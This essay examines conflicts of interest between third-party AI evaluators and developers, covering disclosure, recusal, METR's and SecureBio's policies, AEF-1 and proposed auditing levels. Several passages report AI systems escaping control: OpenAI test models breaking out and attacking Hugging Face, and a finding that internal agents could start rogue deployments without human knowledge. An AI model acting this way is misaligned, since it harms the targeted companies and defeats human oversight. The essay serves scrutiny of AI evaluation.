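# Conflicts of Interest in Third-Party AI Evaluation and the Duty to Disclose Ties to Developers

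## Who evaluates AI developers, and what ties they have

Third-party AI evaluators are outside organisations or people who test AI models and check the safety claims of developers, the companies that build the models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The field is small, and many evaluators know, have worked with or depend on the companies they assess.

Suppose an evaluator has two weeks to test a model before its release, and one of her closest friends is on the team that built it. Nobody pays her for a good result, and her friend hasn't asked her for anything. But if she finds the model dangerous, a release her friend has spent a year working on may be delayed. Does she have to disclose the friendship to her employer, the developer, or the readers of her report? Should a colleague run the test instead? If the developer knows about the friendship and doesn't disclose it, does that change her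 obligations?

### What evaluators do

Much of evaluators' work is testing models before release. They give a model questions or staged scenarios and study its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some tests measure what a model can do, in hacking or biology for example, and others look for bad behaviour such as lying. The developer can then add safeguards, test again and decide whether to release the model. Evaluators have little time for this work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to assess the model Astra, reduced the scope of its assessment, and got only four. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group.

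Developers may also control what outsiders can publish. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. In its summary, METR (2026) wrote that it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review. It added that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should therefore not treat the evaluation as robust oversight. An evaluator needs the developer less when anyone can download the model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels the tests of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 "partnership" and the tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models "no company involvement".

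Evaluators also review risk reports, which are developers' own accounts of the dangers their models pose. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text of its Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) assessed the scope of the redactions, Anthropic's stated reasons for them, the balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency, and how material the redacted passages were. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models and shared non-public information about how they use and monitor AI. METR then judged whether AI agents inside those companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission.

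Outsiders may investigate when something goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page account, and the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published their own 91-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

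An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. The first such arrangements were short. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and later a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks on OpenAI's. The evaluators found new vulnerabilities both times, according to METR's *Updates*, which list the first exercise in March 2026 and the second in October.

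The developer is the first to rely on third-party evaluations, since it decides whether to release the model. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, gives three reasons for outside assessment: it can confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supply missing expertise. Businesses and governments also rely on the results. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. Few of these readers can repeat a test on an unreleased model or read the confidential documents behind a review, so they largely have to trust the evaluator's judgment.

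### What a conflict of interest is

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medical ethics. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993) defined it as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence a professional's judgment about a primary interest. The primary interest is whatever the professional's role exists to serve, such as a patient's welfare, the validity of research or, for an AI evaluator, an accurate account of what a model does and how safe it is. A secondary interest is something else the person cares about, such as earning a living or keeping friends. Secondary interests are usually legitimate, and are a problem only when they affect an evaluator's findings more than they should.

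The words "tends to" matter in this definition. MacKenzie and Cronstein (2006), in *Conflict of Interest*, use "is" instead, which, read literally, means that a conflict begins only once someone's judgment has been influenced. In the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, an Institute of Medicine committee that drew on Thompson's work instead treats a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk, whether or not the secondary interest influences anyone.

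The committee had practical reasons. Outsiders can rarely establish a person's motives, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Most also can't judge the decision on its merits, at least until the damage has happened. The person herself may not know what influenced her. The US Office of Research Integrity's *RCR Casebook* warns that researchers can let legitimate secondary interests take over "knowingly or unknowingly". So an evaluator who says she would never let a friendship affect her findings may be sincere, and may even be right, but she still has a conflict. Pointing out the conflict describes her situation and does not accuse her of bad faith.

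The National Academies committee counted favours to friends and family among secondary interests, alongside professional advancement and recognition. Conflict policies focus on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, but the committee said explicitly that money does not necessarily corrupt more than the other interests do.

Many policies distinguish actual, potential and apparent conflicts, though usage varies. A conflict is actual when an evaluator has a tie to a developer and is judging that developer's work, as when she tests a model her friend built. It is potential when she has the tie but is not yet judging that developer's work, as when her friend works at Anthropic and she is currently testing a DeepSeek model. It is apparent when outsiders would suspect a conflict from what they can see, but the full facts would clear it up. For example, a photograph might show her at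 dinner with a developer's engineer whom she had never met before and has not seen since.

The National Academies committee disliked the distinction between actual and perceived conflicts because it suggests that a conflict becomes actual only when someone gives in to it, at which point the problem is misconduct. The distinction also allows badly informed people's suspicions to be treated as accusations. University rules often keep it anyway. MIT's *Policy and Procedures on Conflicts of Interest in Research* (2017), for example, requires staff to avoid or mitigate "real or perceived" financial conflicts.

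An evaluator who has promised a developer confidentiality and then learns of a danger the public ought to know about has two legitimate but conflicting obligations. The committee called this a conflict of obligation. It is not a conflict of interest, and disclosing her friendships or shares would not resolve it.

Conflicts also vary in severity. To judge how likely undue influence is, the committee asked how valuable the secondary interest is, how long and close the relationship has been, and how much discretion the person has. To judge the possible harm, it asked what is at stake, how far the consequences reach, and whether anyone independent checks the work. A friend of fifteen years who leads the team under test therefore matters more than a former classmate in another department. An evaluator who decides which redactions to contest has far more room to favour someone than one who runs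 a fixed set of questions and reports the score.

AI evaluation leaves evaluators a lot of discretion. The committee reasoned that the more closely work follows standard methods, the less room it leaves for improper influence. But evaluators told NPR that there are no standards for how they work with developers or what goes into their reports, and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings of a test. Evaluators have to interpret ambiguous results, and a friendship or contract with a developer can influence their interpretation even if no one falsifies data.

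### The kinds of tie

A tie is any financial, professional or personal link between an evaluator and a developer or its staff. The main ties in AI evaluation are listed below, along with how each could distort judgment.

- Fees: an evaluator who wants the next contract has a reason to soften a bad report. Apollo Research charges developers a market price, but Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rule out pay that depends on the result, and other grants or investments from clients.
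- Free model access: heavy use of a leading model is expensive, and an evaluator who gets it free may repay it in goodwill. METR takes no funding from AI companies but does use significant free tokens, the units in which developers meter use of their models.
- Dependence on future access: a developer can refuse to share its next unreleased model, so an evaluator may pick its quarrels carefully. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships affected some judgment calls in its four-company risk report.
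- Equity: shares in a developer may lose value if a finding delays a release, and the evaluator who holds them then pays for her own result.
- Past or expected employment: a former employee may keep old loyalties or an old grudge, and someone who hopes for a job at the company has a reason not to offend it.
- Other business with the developer: a firm can lose revenue in one department because of a bad report from another. Accenture, which supplies embedded evaluators to Anthropic, also promotes business adoption of Anthropic's tools.
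- Shared funders: a donor may also invest in the developer, or work there, and the evaluator may hesitate to publish what would hurt the donor. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, once named openness to donations from individual lab employees among its conflicting incentives; METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies.
- Shared offices: people who meet every day find blunt criticism awkward, and they pick up each other's assumptions. METR works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some developers' staff.
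- Friendship and partnership: an evaluator may want to spare someone she loves. If that person is her partner, his salary and shares are probably part of her own household's finances, so the tie is financial as well.

Several of these ties can also bias an evaluator against a developer. An evaluator whose partner works for a rival developer, for example, has a reason to be too harsh. Equity and friendships belong to individual evaluators, whose colleagues may have neither, but free tokens and the hope of future access affect everyone in the organisation.

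People who work in the same small field often know each other without being friends. Almost every evaluator knows people at AI developers in this way, so it is hard to say whether such acquaintance should count as a tie.

### Four responses and three audiences

An evaluator with a conflict of interest can disclose the tie to those who rely on her work, recuse herself so that someone else does the evaluation, or end the tie. She or her organisation can also decline the work.

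Disclosure leaves the risk in place, so readers have to allow for it. Recusal takes the person with the conflict off the evaluation, which works for shares or a marriage but not for free tokens that a developer gives the whole organisation. Apollo Research recuses anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company. Ending the tie works best for financial ties, since an evaluator can sell shares or stop accepting a donor's money, but it would be unreasonable to ask her to end a friendship.

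An evaluator can remove a conflict of interest by declining the work, but then the evaluation may not happen. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, so a better-placed substitute may not exist. The National Academies committee would allow an institution to let a person with a conflict take part if safeguards have reduced the risks and the expected benefits exceed them. Its example was a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery and helps design an early trial, because safe use of the product may require the scientist's involvement.

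Disclosure can go to three audiences with different needs. One is the evaluator's own employer, which needs names and details because it decides who works on what. This internal disclosure can be strict. At the AI safety group Apart Research (2025), managers have 48 hours to report a romantic relationship within their reporting line.

The developer may want to know about an evaluator's ties so it can protect itself, most obviously when the evaluator's partner works for a competitor. But the developer is a poor check on ties that favour it, because it has little reason to complain that an evaluator is too friendly.

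The public needs to know enough about an evaluator's ties to decide how far to trust its report. A tie is material if a reasonable reader would want to know about it before relying on the evaluation. Disclosing a friendship seldom requires naming the friend, who also has a claim to privacy. The National Academies committee thought institutions could limit outside disclosure to the minimum of identifying detail, and that aggregate information would be enough for some purposes. METR did roughly this when, as NPR reported, it disclosed without naming anyone that some people directly involved in a project had close personal relationships with AI company staff.

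### Why the question became pressing in autumn 2026

Few people outside the field had reason to care about evaluators' ties to developers until the summer of 2026, when AI systems acted in ways their developers had not expected in a series of incidents. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring outside evaluators into his company, and OpenAI and most of the largest US technology companies backed the idea within weeks. Embedding evaluators this way will make their associations with developers longer and closer, which increases the risk by the National Academies committee's reasoning.

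The evaluators are also much smaller than the companies they are meant to check. CNBC (2026) reported in October that METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff, even after securing about $71 million in commitments in six months. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that working unpaid is not enough to make an auditor independent, because an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report must also wonder whether it will lose future business. Anthropic conceded that there were not yet any standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled system for funding them.

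Contact between evaluators and developers' staff has itself become a source of dispute. OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputed Balesni's account and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

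## The case for disclosing ties and continuing the work

Some evaluators think that a person with ties to a developer can usually still evaluate its models. They think evaluators should reduce their conflicts of interest where they can, publish the rest, and let readers decide how far to trust the results. METR and SecureBio both work roughly this way. Some universities take a similar approach. MIT advises researchers, "When in doubt, disclose," and under its *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy*, it eliminates some conflicts but often manages them instead so that the research can continue.

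The case depends on three claims: few people have the skills to evaluate advanced AI, evaluators need developers' cooperation, and readers who know about a tie can allow for it. Someone who accepts all three will think that barring everyone with ties would do more harm than the ties do.

### Why evaluators with ties are hard to replace

Experts with no ties to AI companies or their employees can be hard to find, according to Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the UK systems assurance consultancy Adelard. Bloomfield, who has worked in nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that an evaluator needs expertise, which probably means "their paths, their careers have crossed". The evaluator METR also advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs, so it is probably trying to hire many of the same people.

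Much of an evaluator's skill lies in elicitation, or getting a model to show the most it can do. A model may fail a hacking task because the task is too hard, or because the tester gave it poor tools or unclear instructions. A clumsy tester may report that a dangerous model is harmless, and an evaluator who wanted to please the developer would make the same mistake. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that whether it expanded its evaluation work would depend partly on its success in hiring and on the expertise that good elicitation requires.

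Some evaluations also need expertise from outside AI. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), employees with backgrounds in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics questioned the model manually to see how it handled requests that could serve either research or harm. A person without personal ties to OpenAI could not have replaced them without training in virology.

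Evaluation teams have little time to replace someone who has a conflict of interest. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release. If a manager learns on the first day that an evaluator is close to someone on the developer's team, he may have to choose between keeping her on the project and testing less.

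Ties to a developer can even help an evaluator. A former employee may know which records the company keeps and whom to ask for them. Many staff at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving have close personal ties to organisations that benefit from its grants. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* describes such connections as a source of both useful context and conflicts.

Skilled evaluators also need access, and developers mostly decide who gets it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power". For its risk report on four developers, METR received access to the companies' internal models and to the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. An outsider who refused all cooperation could test only released models and would learn little about the internal ones.

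This dependence is ongoing. Between late June and early November 2026, METR published six assessments of models, incidents or risk reports at OpenAI and Anthropic. At least four of them required access to unreleased models or internal systems. An evaluator that fell out with either company could lose much of its work, and the public would not get the findings.

The need for access excuses some ties better than others. It explains why an evaluator accepts free use of a model and tries to stay on good terms with the company, but not why someone whose partner works at OpenAI should evaluate OpenAI's models, because a colleague could use the same access. Only her skills could justify assigning her the work, and her employer would have to show that nobody else on its staff has them. METR, which has fewer than 50 full-time staff, will be able to show this in some cases but not all.

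### How a reader can allow for a tie

A numerical example illustrates the claim that readers can allow for a tie. Suppose that, before seeing an evaluator's verdict, a reader thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The table compares three evaluators. The first two columns of figures are invented, and the last two are calculated from them using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

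| Evaluator | Reports a dangerous model as dangerous | Reports a safe model as dangerous | Chance of danger after a "safe" verdict | Chance of danger after a "dangerous" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, no ties | 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Skilled, close friend on the team | 50% | 5% | 34% | 91% |
| Unskilled, no ties | 55% | 45% | 45% | 55% |

The evaluator with a friend on the team gives the model the benefit of the doubt, so she calls half of all dangerous models safe, along with 95% of safe ones. After a "safe" verdict from her, the chance of danger is 50 / (50 + 95), or about 34%. A reader who didn't know about the friendship would put it at 20% and be too confident, but disclosure would let the reader correct for it.

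But her "dangerous" verdict is stronger evidence than the same verdict from an evaluator with no ties, because she is reluctant to give it. Both of her verdicts are also more informative than those of the unskilled evaluator, whose reports barely shift the reader's estimate from 50%. Supporters of disclosure can therefore argue that an expert with a known bias may be more useful than an impartial amateur.

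SecureBio's report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how a reader might use knowledge of an evaluator's ties. SecureBio thanked OpenAI for letting it test the model and wrote that it looked forward to working with developers again. It also reported that the model refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. A reader might discount the warm tone because SecureBio depends on companies such as OpenAI for early access, but has no reason to think that this dependence led SecureBio to understate the refusal rate.

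Disclosing the friendship doesn't make the evaluator more accurate. She still misses half of the dangerous models, and readers who know about the friendship can't tell which ones she missed. They only become less sure of her favourable verdicts. This is a reason to reduce a conflict before disclosing it, for example by having a second person check the evaluator's judgment.

Real readers also don't know how biased an evaluator is. They have to guess from what she tells them, and the experimental evidence is mixed on whether their guesses are reliable. At a minimum, they need to know which way the tie is likely to bias her and how strongly.

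### METR's policy

In the short statement of its conflict of interest policy, METR says its highest priority is the accuracy and impartiality of its assessments of companies. It commits to "mitigating conflicts of interest where possible" and to disclosing "any unmitigated conflicts" in its reports on those assessments.

METR puts mitigation first, which seems right given the numbers above. But "where possible" leaves room for judgment. If an evaluator's tie is a friendship, for example, her manager may be able to remove the conflict only by taking her off the project and losing her skills.

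METR promises to disclose ties in the report itself. This is more useful than a general notice on a website, because ties differ between projects. If an evaluator's brother works at Google, that may be irrelevant when she assesses Anthropic, or it might make her too harsh on a competitor. Readers who see the tie beside the findings can consider whether it influenced them.

The word "unmitigated" is more of a problem, because if METR decides that it has dealt with a conflict, its statement does not commit it to disclosing that conflict. Suppose an evaluator sells her OpenAI shares a week before she starts testing an OpenAI model. METR might consider the conflict resolved, while a reader might wonder whether she still feels loyal to the company. SecureBio's commitment is broader here, since it covers any potential conflict relevant to the assessment.

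METR leaves the details to a longer policy. Its short statement doesn't specify which relationships count, who decides when staff must step aside, or what terms apply to former employers and shares. NPR reported that METR had recently established the policy and that it involves balancing "required skills and potential bias".

The balance between skill and bias could depend a great deal on the task. If the evaluator whose close friend helped build the model is the only person who knows how to run a difficult hacking test, her employer might let her run it but have a colleague interpret the results. It would have less reason to let her negotiate redactions with the developer, because that work depends more on judgment and less on rare technical skill. Dividing the work this way can keep most of her expertise while limiting her opportunities to favour anyone.

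METR does the weighing itself, often under a deadline, when it has a reason to find every expert indispensable. Outsiders can't check the result unless METR explains it. METR could do that in a sentence saying why the evaluator stayed on the project and which tasks someone else took over.

METR is much stricter about money. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies and takes no compensation for its risk assessments. The difference makes sense, because money is easier to replace than expertise. METR can turn to other funders, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. Apollo Research, which also publishes its conflicts, charges developers a market rate.

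Confidentiality may limit what METR can disclose. According to *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR assigns information, including its relationships with AI labs and its funding, to six levels that range from public to "internally siloed". So if a report doesn't mention an arrangement with a developer, readers can't tell whether there is none or it is confidential. METR could reduce this doubt by stating when it has left out a relevant tie, much as it already tells readers whether redactions removed anything important.

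### What METR has disclosed

NPR quoted several disclosures from a METR report, which NPR did not name. METR wrote that its work with non-public models and its free use of AI companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It said that it otherwise took no payment from the companies or their employees and had autonomy over its research methods. It also mentioned its shared office at Constellation and close personal relationships between some people on the project and AI company staff.

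These statements cover four kinds of tie: free access, dependence on good relations, a shared office and personal relationships. METR was candid to list them, since it could have made itself look better by mentioning only that it takes no payment. But readers can't tell from a list of ties whether any of them affected the work.

METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report* that its need for strong working relationships had influenced the design of the exercise. Until it approved the use of its non-public information, each of the four companies could withdraw without readers learning that it had taken part. The need for good relations also led METR to set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

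Readers can use this to judge the report's findings. If the report doesn't single out one company as worse than the others, that is weak evidence that the four were equally careful, because METR was avoiding such comparisons. The report's overall finding was that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR had little reason to invent a conclusion so unwelcome to companies it wanted to stay on good terms with.

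METR also said the companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. The companies could redact or anonymise their own non-public information, and METR noted this only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It stood by those conclusions, but conceded that deciding which redactions to note was subjective.

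### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

METR gave an even fuller account of its terms after OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) names the people who worked at OpenAI's premises: METR employees Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR. They spent six days there over three visits.

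OpenAI and METR had planned a single two-day visit. The investigators then sent OpenAI a report questioning how it had compiled its data, and OpenAI invited them back. After they noted in a second report that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them again and gave them a more comprehensive set. By the end, it had shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. This supports the claim that cooperation produces better evidence and shows that an evaluator can complain about gaps without losing access, at least when the company wants the investigation to succeed.

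METR took no payment for the work but accepted free API credits, which cover use of a developer's models through its programming interface. It estimated that it used about $400,000 of credits during the investigation. The figure is useful because "free access" could otherwise mean anything from a few hundred dollars to several million. METR spent the credits on experiments for the investigation, so they were more like free laboratory time than a fee. But the companies' free tokens also support METR's general research and engineering, and losing them would be expensive for an organisation that relies on them.

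OpenAI set important limits. The investigators could cover only the dates it chose, and could not examine its own investigation process or planned remedies. METR could describe the general scope and terms of the engagement, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. For intellectual property reasons, OpenAI allowed METR to quote only 30 excerpts from its models' reasoning, although METR's private report to the company had contained more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases.

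METR summarized the redactions on the first page. It wrote that, apart from redactions explicitly noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment of what was important, but they don't have to guess whether METR thinks OpenAI hid something that mattered.

OpenAI also commented on the draft, and in response METR made corrections and some changes to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR explained in a footnote that it relies on strong working relationships with companies and did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. It wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process". It stood by its substantive claims and conclusions.

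This footnote is a good example of the disclosure that supporters want. In it, METR tells readers what it wanted, which way that might bias its work, and which parts were affected. Readers might reasonably trust the factual findings more than the report's tone, including its praise for OpenAI's openness. But METR is vouching for its own conclusions, and people who learn about the investigation from news stories may never see the footnote.

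METR's terms also changed from one project to the next. OpenAI had the legal right to block some conclusions in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, whereas the four companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* had no right to approve the public text. Readers therefore need to know the terms of each evaluation, which they can't learn from a general description of how METR works with developers.

### AEF-1 and SecureBio

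If each evaluator decides for itself what to disclose, readers can't easily compare reports or notice what is missing. AEF-1 is an attempt to solve this, and includes a list of questions about evaluation conditions and conflicts of interest. According to NPR, several organisations have voluntarily adopted it.

Evaluators developed the standard for their own use. The AI Evaluator Forum planned to release it at its launch event in San Diego. Transluce's page for the event, *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists speakers from METR, SecureBio, the research institute RAND and the nonprofit lab Transluce, among others. Evaluators know from experience what developers try to control, but they would also have to meet the standard themselves, which gives them a reason not to make it too demanding.

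SecureBio helped develop AEF-1 and has published an account of how it meets the standard. SecureBio groups its practices under five headings: access and resources, conflicts of interest, analytic autonomy, transparent methods and results, and sensitive information. Under conflicts of interest, it makes these commitments:

- It asks some for-profit companies to cover the costs of an assessment and accepts no funding for others. Every public report states whether it received funding.
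- It never accepts funding that depends on the results.
- It doesn't let developers exercise organisational or financial control over its research or assessments.
- It discloses other potential conflicts that are relevant to the assessment.

A reader can turn these into questions for any evaluator: who paid, did the payment depend on the result, could the developer control the work, and does anything else about the evaluator's situation matter? A fixed set of questions makes omissions easier to spot. An evaluator who writes her own disclosure can leave out her shares without drawing attention, but if a form asks about shares, she has to mention them, leave the answer blank or lie.

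SecureBio's other commitments limit how a developer could exploit a tie. SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. Developers see a report before publication and can identify confidential business information for redaction, but they have no authority to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. SecureBio tells readers if redactions materially affect its conclusions. These terms are stricter than those of the Hugging Face investigation, in which OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the scope and terms of the work.

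According to SecureBio's completed AEF-1 disclosure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio had four business days (six calendar days, as NPR reported) for its assessment instead of the agreed five. Four business days is a fifth of the 20 that the standard describes as often necessary.

In its report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio (2026) said it had access from 2 to 9 April, or eight calendar days. OpenAI had allowed more time for an earlier model. Readers can compare the two periods only because SecureBio published both.

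The Astra figures describe working conditions rather than friendships or money, but readers can use them in much the same way. If SecureBio found nothing alarming in some area after four days, that is weak evidence that nothing is there, but the short time is no reason to doubt anything alarming it did find. The disclosure also makes public that OpenAI gave SecureBio less time than promised, which may make OpenAI more reluctant to do so again.

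If SecureBio had refused to work on such terms, the public would have had less evidence about Astra, and OpenAI could have released the model anyway. The case for refusing is stronger if evaluators accept four days every time, because a developer would then have little reason to offer 20, and the same disclosure would appear in report after report without changing anything.

### Vague and specific statements

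Another objection is that many disclosures are too general to be useful. METR, for example, said in a statement quoted by NPR that some people on a project "have close personal relationships with AI company staff". A reader can't tell how many people that is, whether they ran the tests or wrote the conclusions, or whether the relationships are marriages or old friendships. The quoted sentence also doesn't name the company, so the reader can't tell whether the bias might run for or against the developer under test.

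In a small field, such a sentence would also be true of most evaluations. Readers who expect it in every report learn almost nothing from seeing it in this one, and it doesn't help them decide whether to trust this report more or less than others.

Compare an invented statement about a test of an OpenAI model:

> One of the four evaluators lives with an OpenAI engineer who did not work on this model. She designed the hacking tests but did not interpret the results or discuss redactions with OpenAI. A colleague with no close ties to OpenAI staff scored the ambiguous cases independently and reached the same conclusions.

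This three-sentence disclosure gives the evaluator's role, the kind of tie and the safeguard. A reader who knows her role can look hardest at the design of the hacking tests, where she might have made the model seem less dangerous than it is by setting tasks that were too hard or giving it poor tools. The kind of tie suggests that money is involved as well as affection. The reader also learns from the safeguard that someone else checked the judgments most open to bias. The reader might then trust the scores almost as much as those of an evaluator with no ties, while keeping some doubts about the choice of tests.

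Evaluators already disclose other matters this precisely. METR gave a figure for its API credits and identified the stages of its work that its wish for good relations had affected. SecureBio reported how many days it had expected and how many it received. So the objection is a fair criticism of how evaluators disclose personal relationships, but it doesn't show that disclosure in general is too vague to help.

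Privacy is an obvious reason for evaluators to be vaguer about relationships. METR named the three people who worked at OpenAI's premises. If it had added that one of them lived with an OpenAI engineer, colleagues and journalists could soon have identified the engineer, who may never have agreed to appear in a public report, even anonymously.

An organisation can often describe a tie specifically without identifying the people involved. It can leave out names and sex, and use broad categories such as "partner or close relative" and "close friend". It can say which company the person works for and whether they worked on the model, without giving their job. It can also describe the safeguard in full, since doing so reveals nothing about the relationship.

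This won't always work, because on a team of two or three, even "one evaluator has a partner at the company" may identify the couple. If the organisation can't tell readers enough to take the tie into account without exposing someone's private life, it can't rely on disclosure and has a strong reason to give the work to someone else.

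## The case that disclosure is not enough

Other people who work on AI evaluation think evaluators should remove many of the ties that METR and SecureBio disclose. They want anyone with a financial interest in a developer not to evaluate it, and they want funding that the developer doesn't control. They argue that disclosing a bias lets readers trust a report less but doesn't make the report less biased.

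### What disclosure leaves in place

Suppose the evaluator with a close friend on the team and her equally skilled colleague with no ties each test 100 models, half of them dangerous. With the invented figures used earlier, she clears 25 dangerous models and her colleague clears 10, whether or not she discloses the friendship.

It may also make her work useless. Suppose a hospital will adopt a model only if the chance that it is dangerous is below 25%. After a "safe" verdict from the colleague, the chance is 20%, so the hospital adopts the model. After a "safe" verdict from the friend, the hospital, knowing about the friendship, puts the chance at 34% and declines. It would also decline after a "dangerous" verdict, so nothing she reports can affect its decision. Disclosure has saved the hospital from a mistake, but the hospital still lacks an evaluation it can act on, which it would have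 had if she had recused herself.

Bias can also affect what an evaluator leaves out. She might drop a line of tests after the first results look bad for her friend, or let the developer redact a passage she would otherwise have fought to keep. The report then contains no claim for the reader to distrust. A reader who knows about the friendship might suspect an omission but can't tell what is missing.

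A developer that pays for an evaluation may even control the disclosure. In November 2024, the nonprofit Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had helped fund it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch AI had signed an agreement that prevented it from revealing this until OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. A post on the forum LessWrong claimed that the more than 60 mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement.

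OpenAI also had many of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train its models on them. The Decoder reported no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, and Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed OpenAI's reported score was accurate. But he said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI hadn't seen. Epoch AI later admitted that it should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership. Readers learned that OpenAI had paid for the test only when OpenAI allowed the disclosure, on the day it announced a record score.

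### What *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for stricter rules. Its 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, though not every author endorses every claim. It defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, using deep access to non-public information. An auditor would examine the whole company, including how it makes decisions and the models it uses only internally.

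Under one proposal, auditors would hold no direct financial stake in the companies they assess, avoid relying on any one client for much of their revenue, and keep auditing separate from consulting. Public registers would list auditors' affiliations and financial interests, and people moving between developers and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait through a cooling-off period.

Brundage and colleagues agree with AEF-1 that payment should never depend on results, but they don't think this goes far enough. An auditor with a fixed fee may still believe that her next contract, or her access to the next model, depends on a favourable report. If developers choose their own auditors, they can shop for lenient ones. Brundage and colleagues argue that standard contract terms would make this harder, but they would prefer a payment system in which auditors don't depend financially on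 the companies they audit. They called for progress towards one by the end of 2026.

A footnote to the plan relaxes its rule on shares. Many AI experts own shares in leading developers, and excluding them all might leave too few qualified auditors. The footnote therefore recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company under audit, but allows other team members to hold it if they disclose it. So even this plan relies on disclosure for some financial ties.

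How strict the rules are depends on how much confidence an audit is meant to provide. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs in the table are their rough estimates.

| Level | Typical length | Rules on independence | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Standard disclosure of conflicts | $300,000 to $600,000 |
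| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months | Cooling-off periods, several sources of revenue, published terms of engagement | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Stricter financial disclosure, and payment from a source other than the developer | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several independently selected teams with no shared dependencies, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

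At AAL-1, auditors largely take the developer's statements at face value. At AAL-4, they assume the developer may be trying to deceive them. The authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet. So the levels they recommend for now would let a developer pay its own auditor, as long as the auditor discloses its conflicts.

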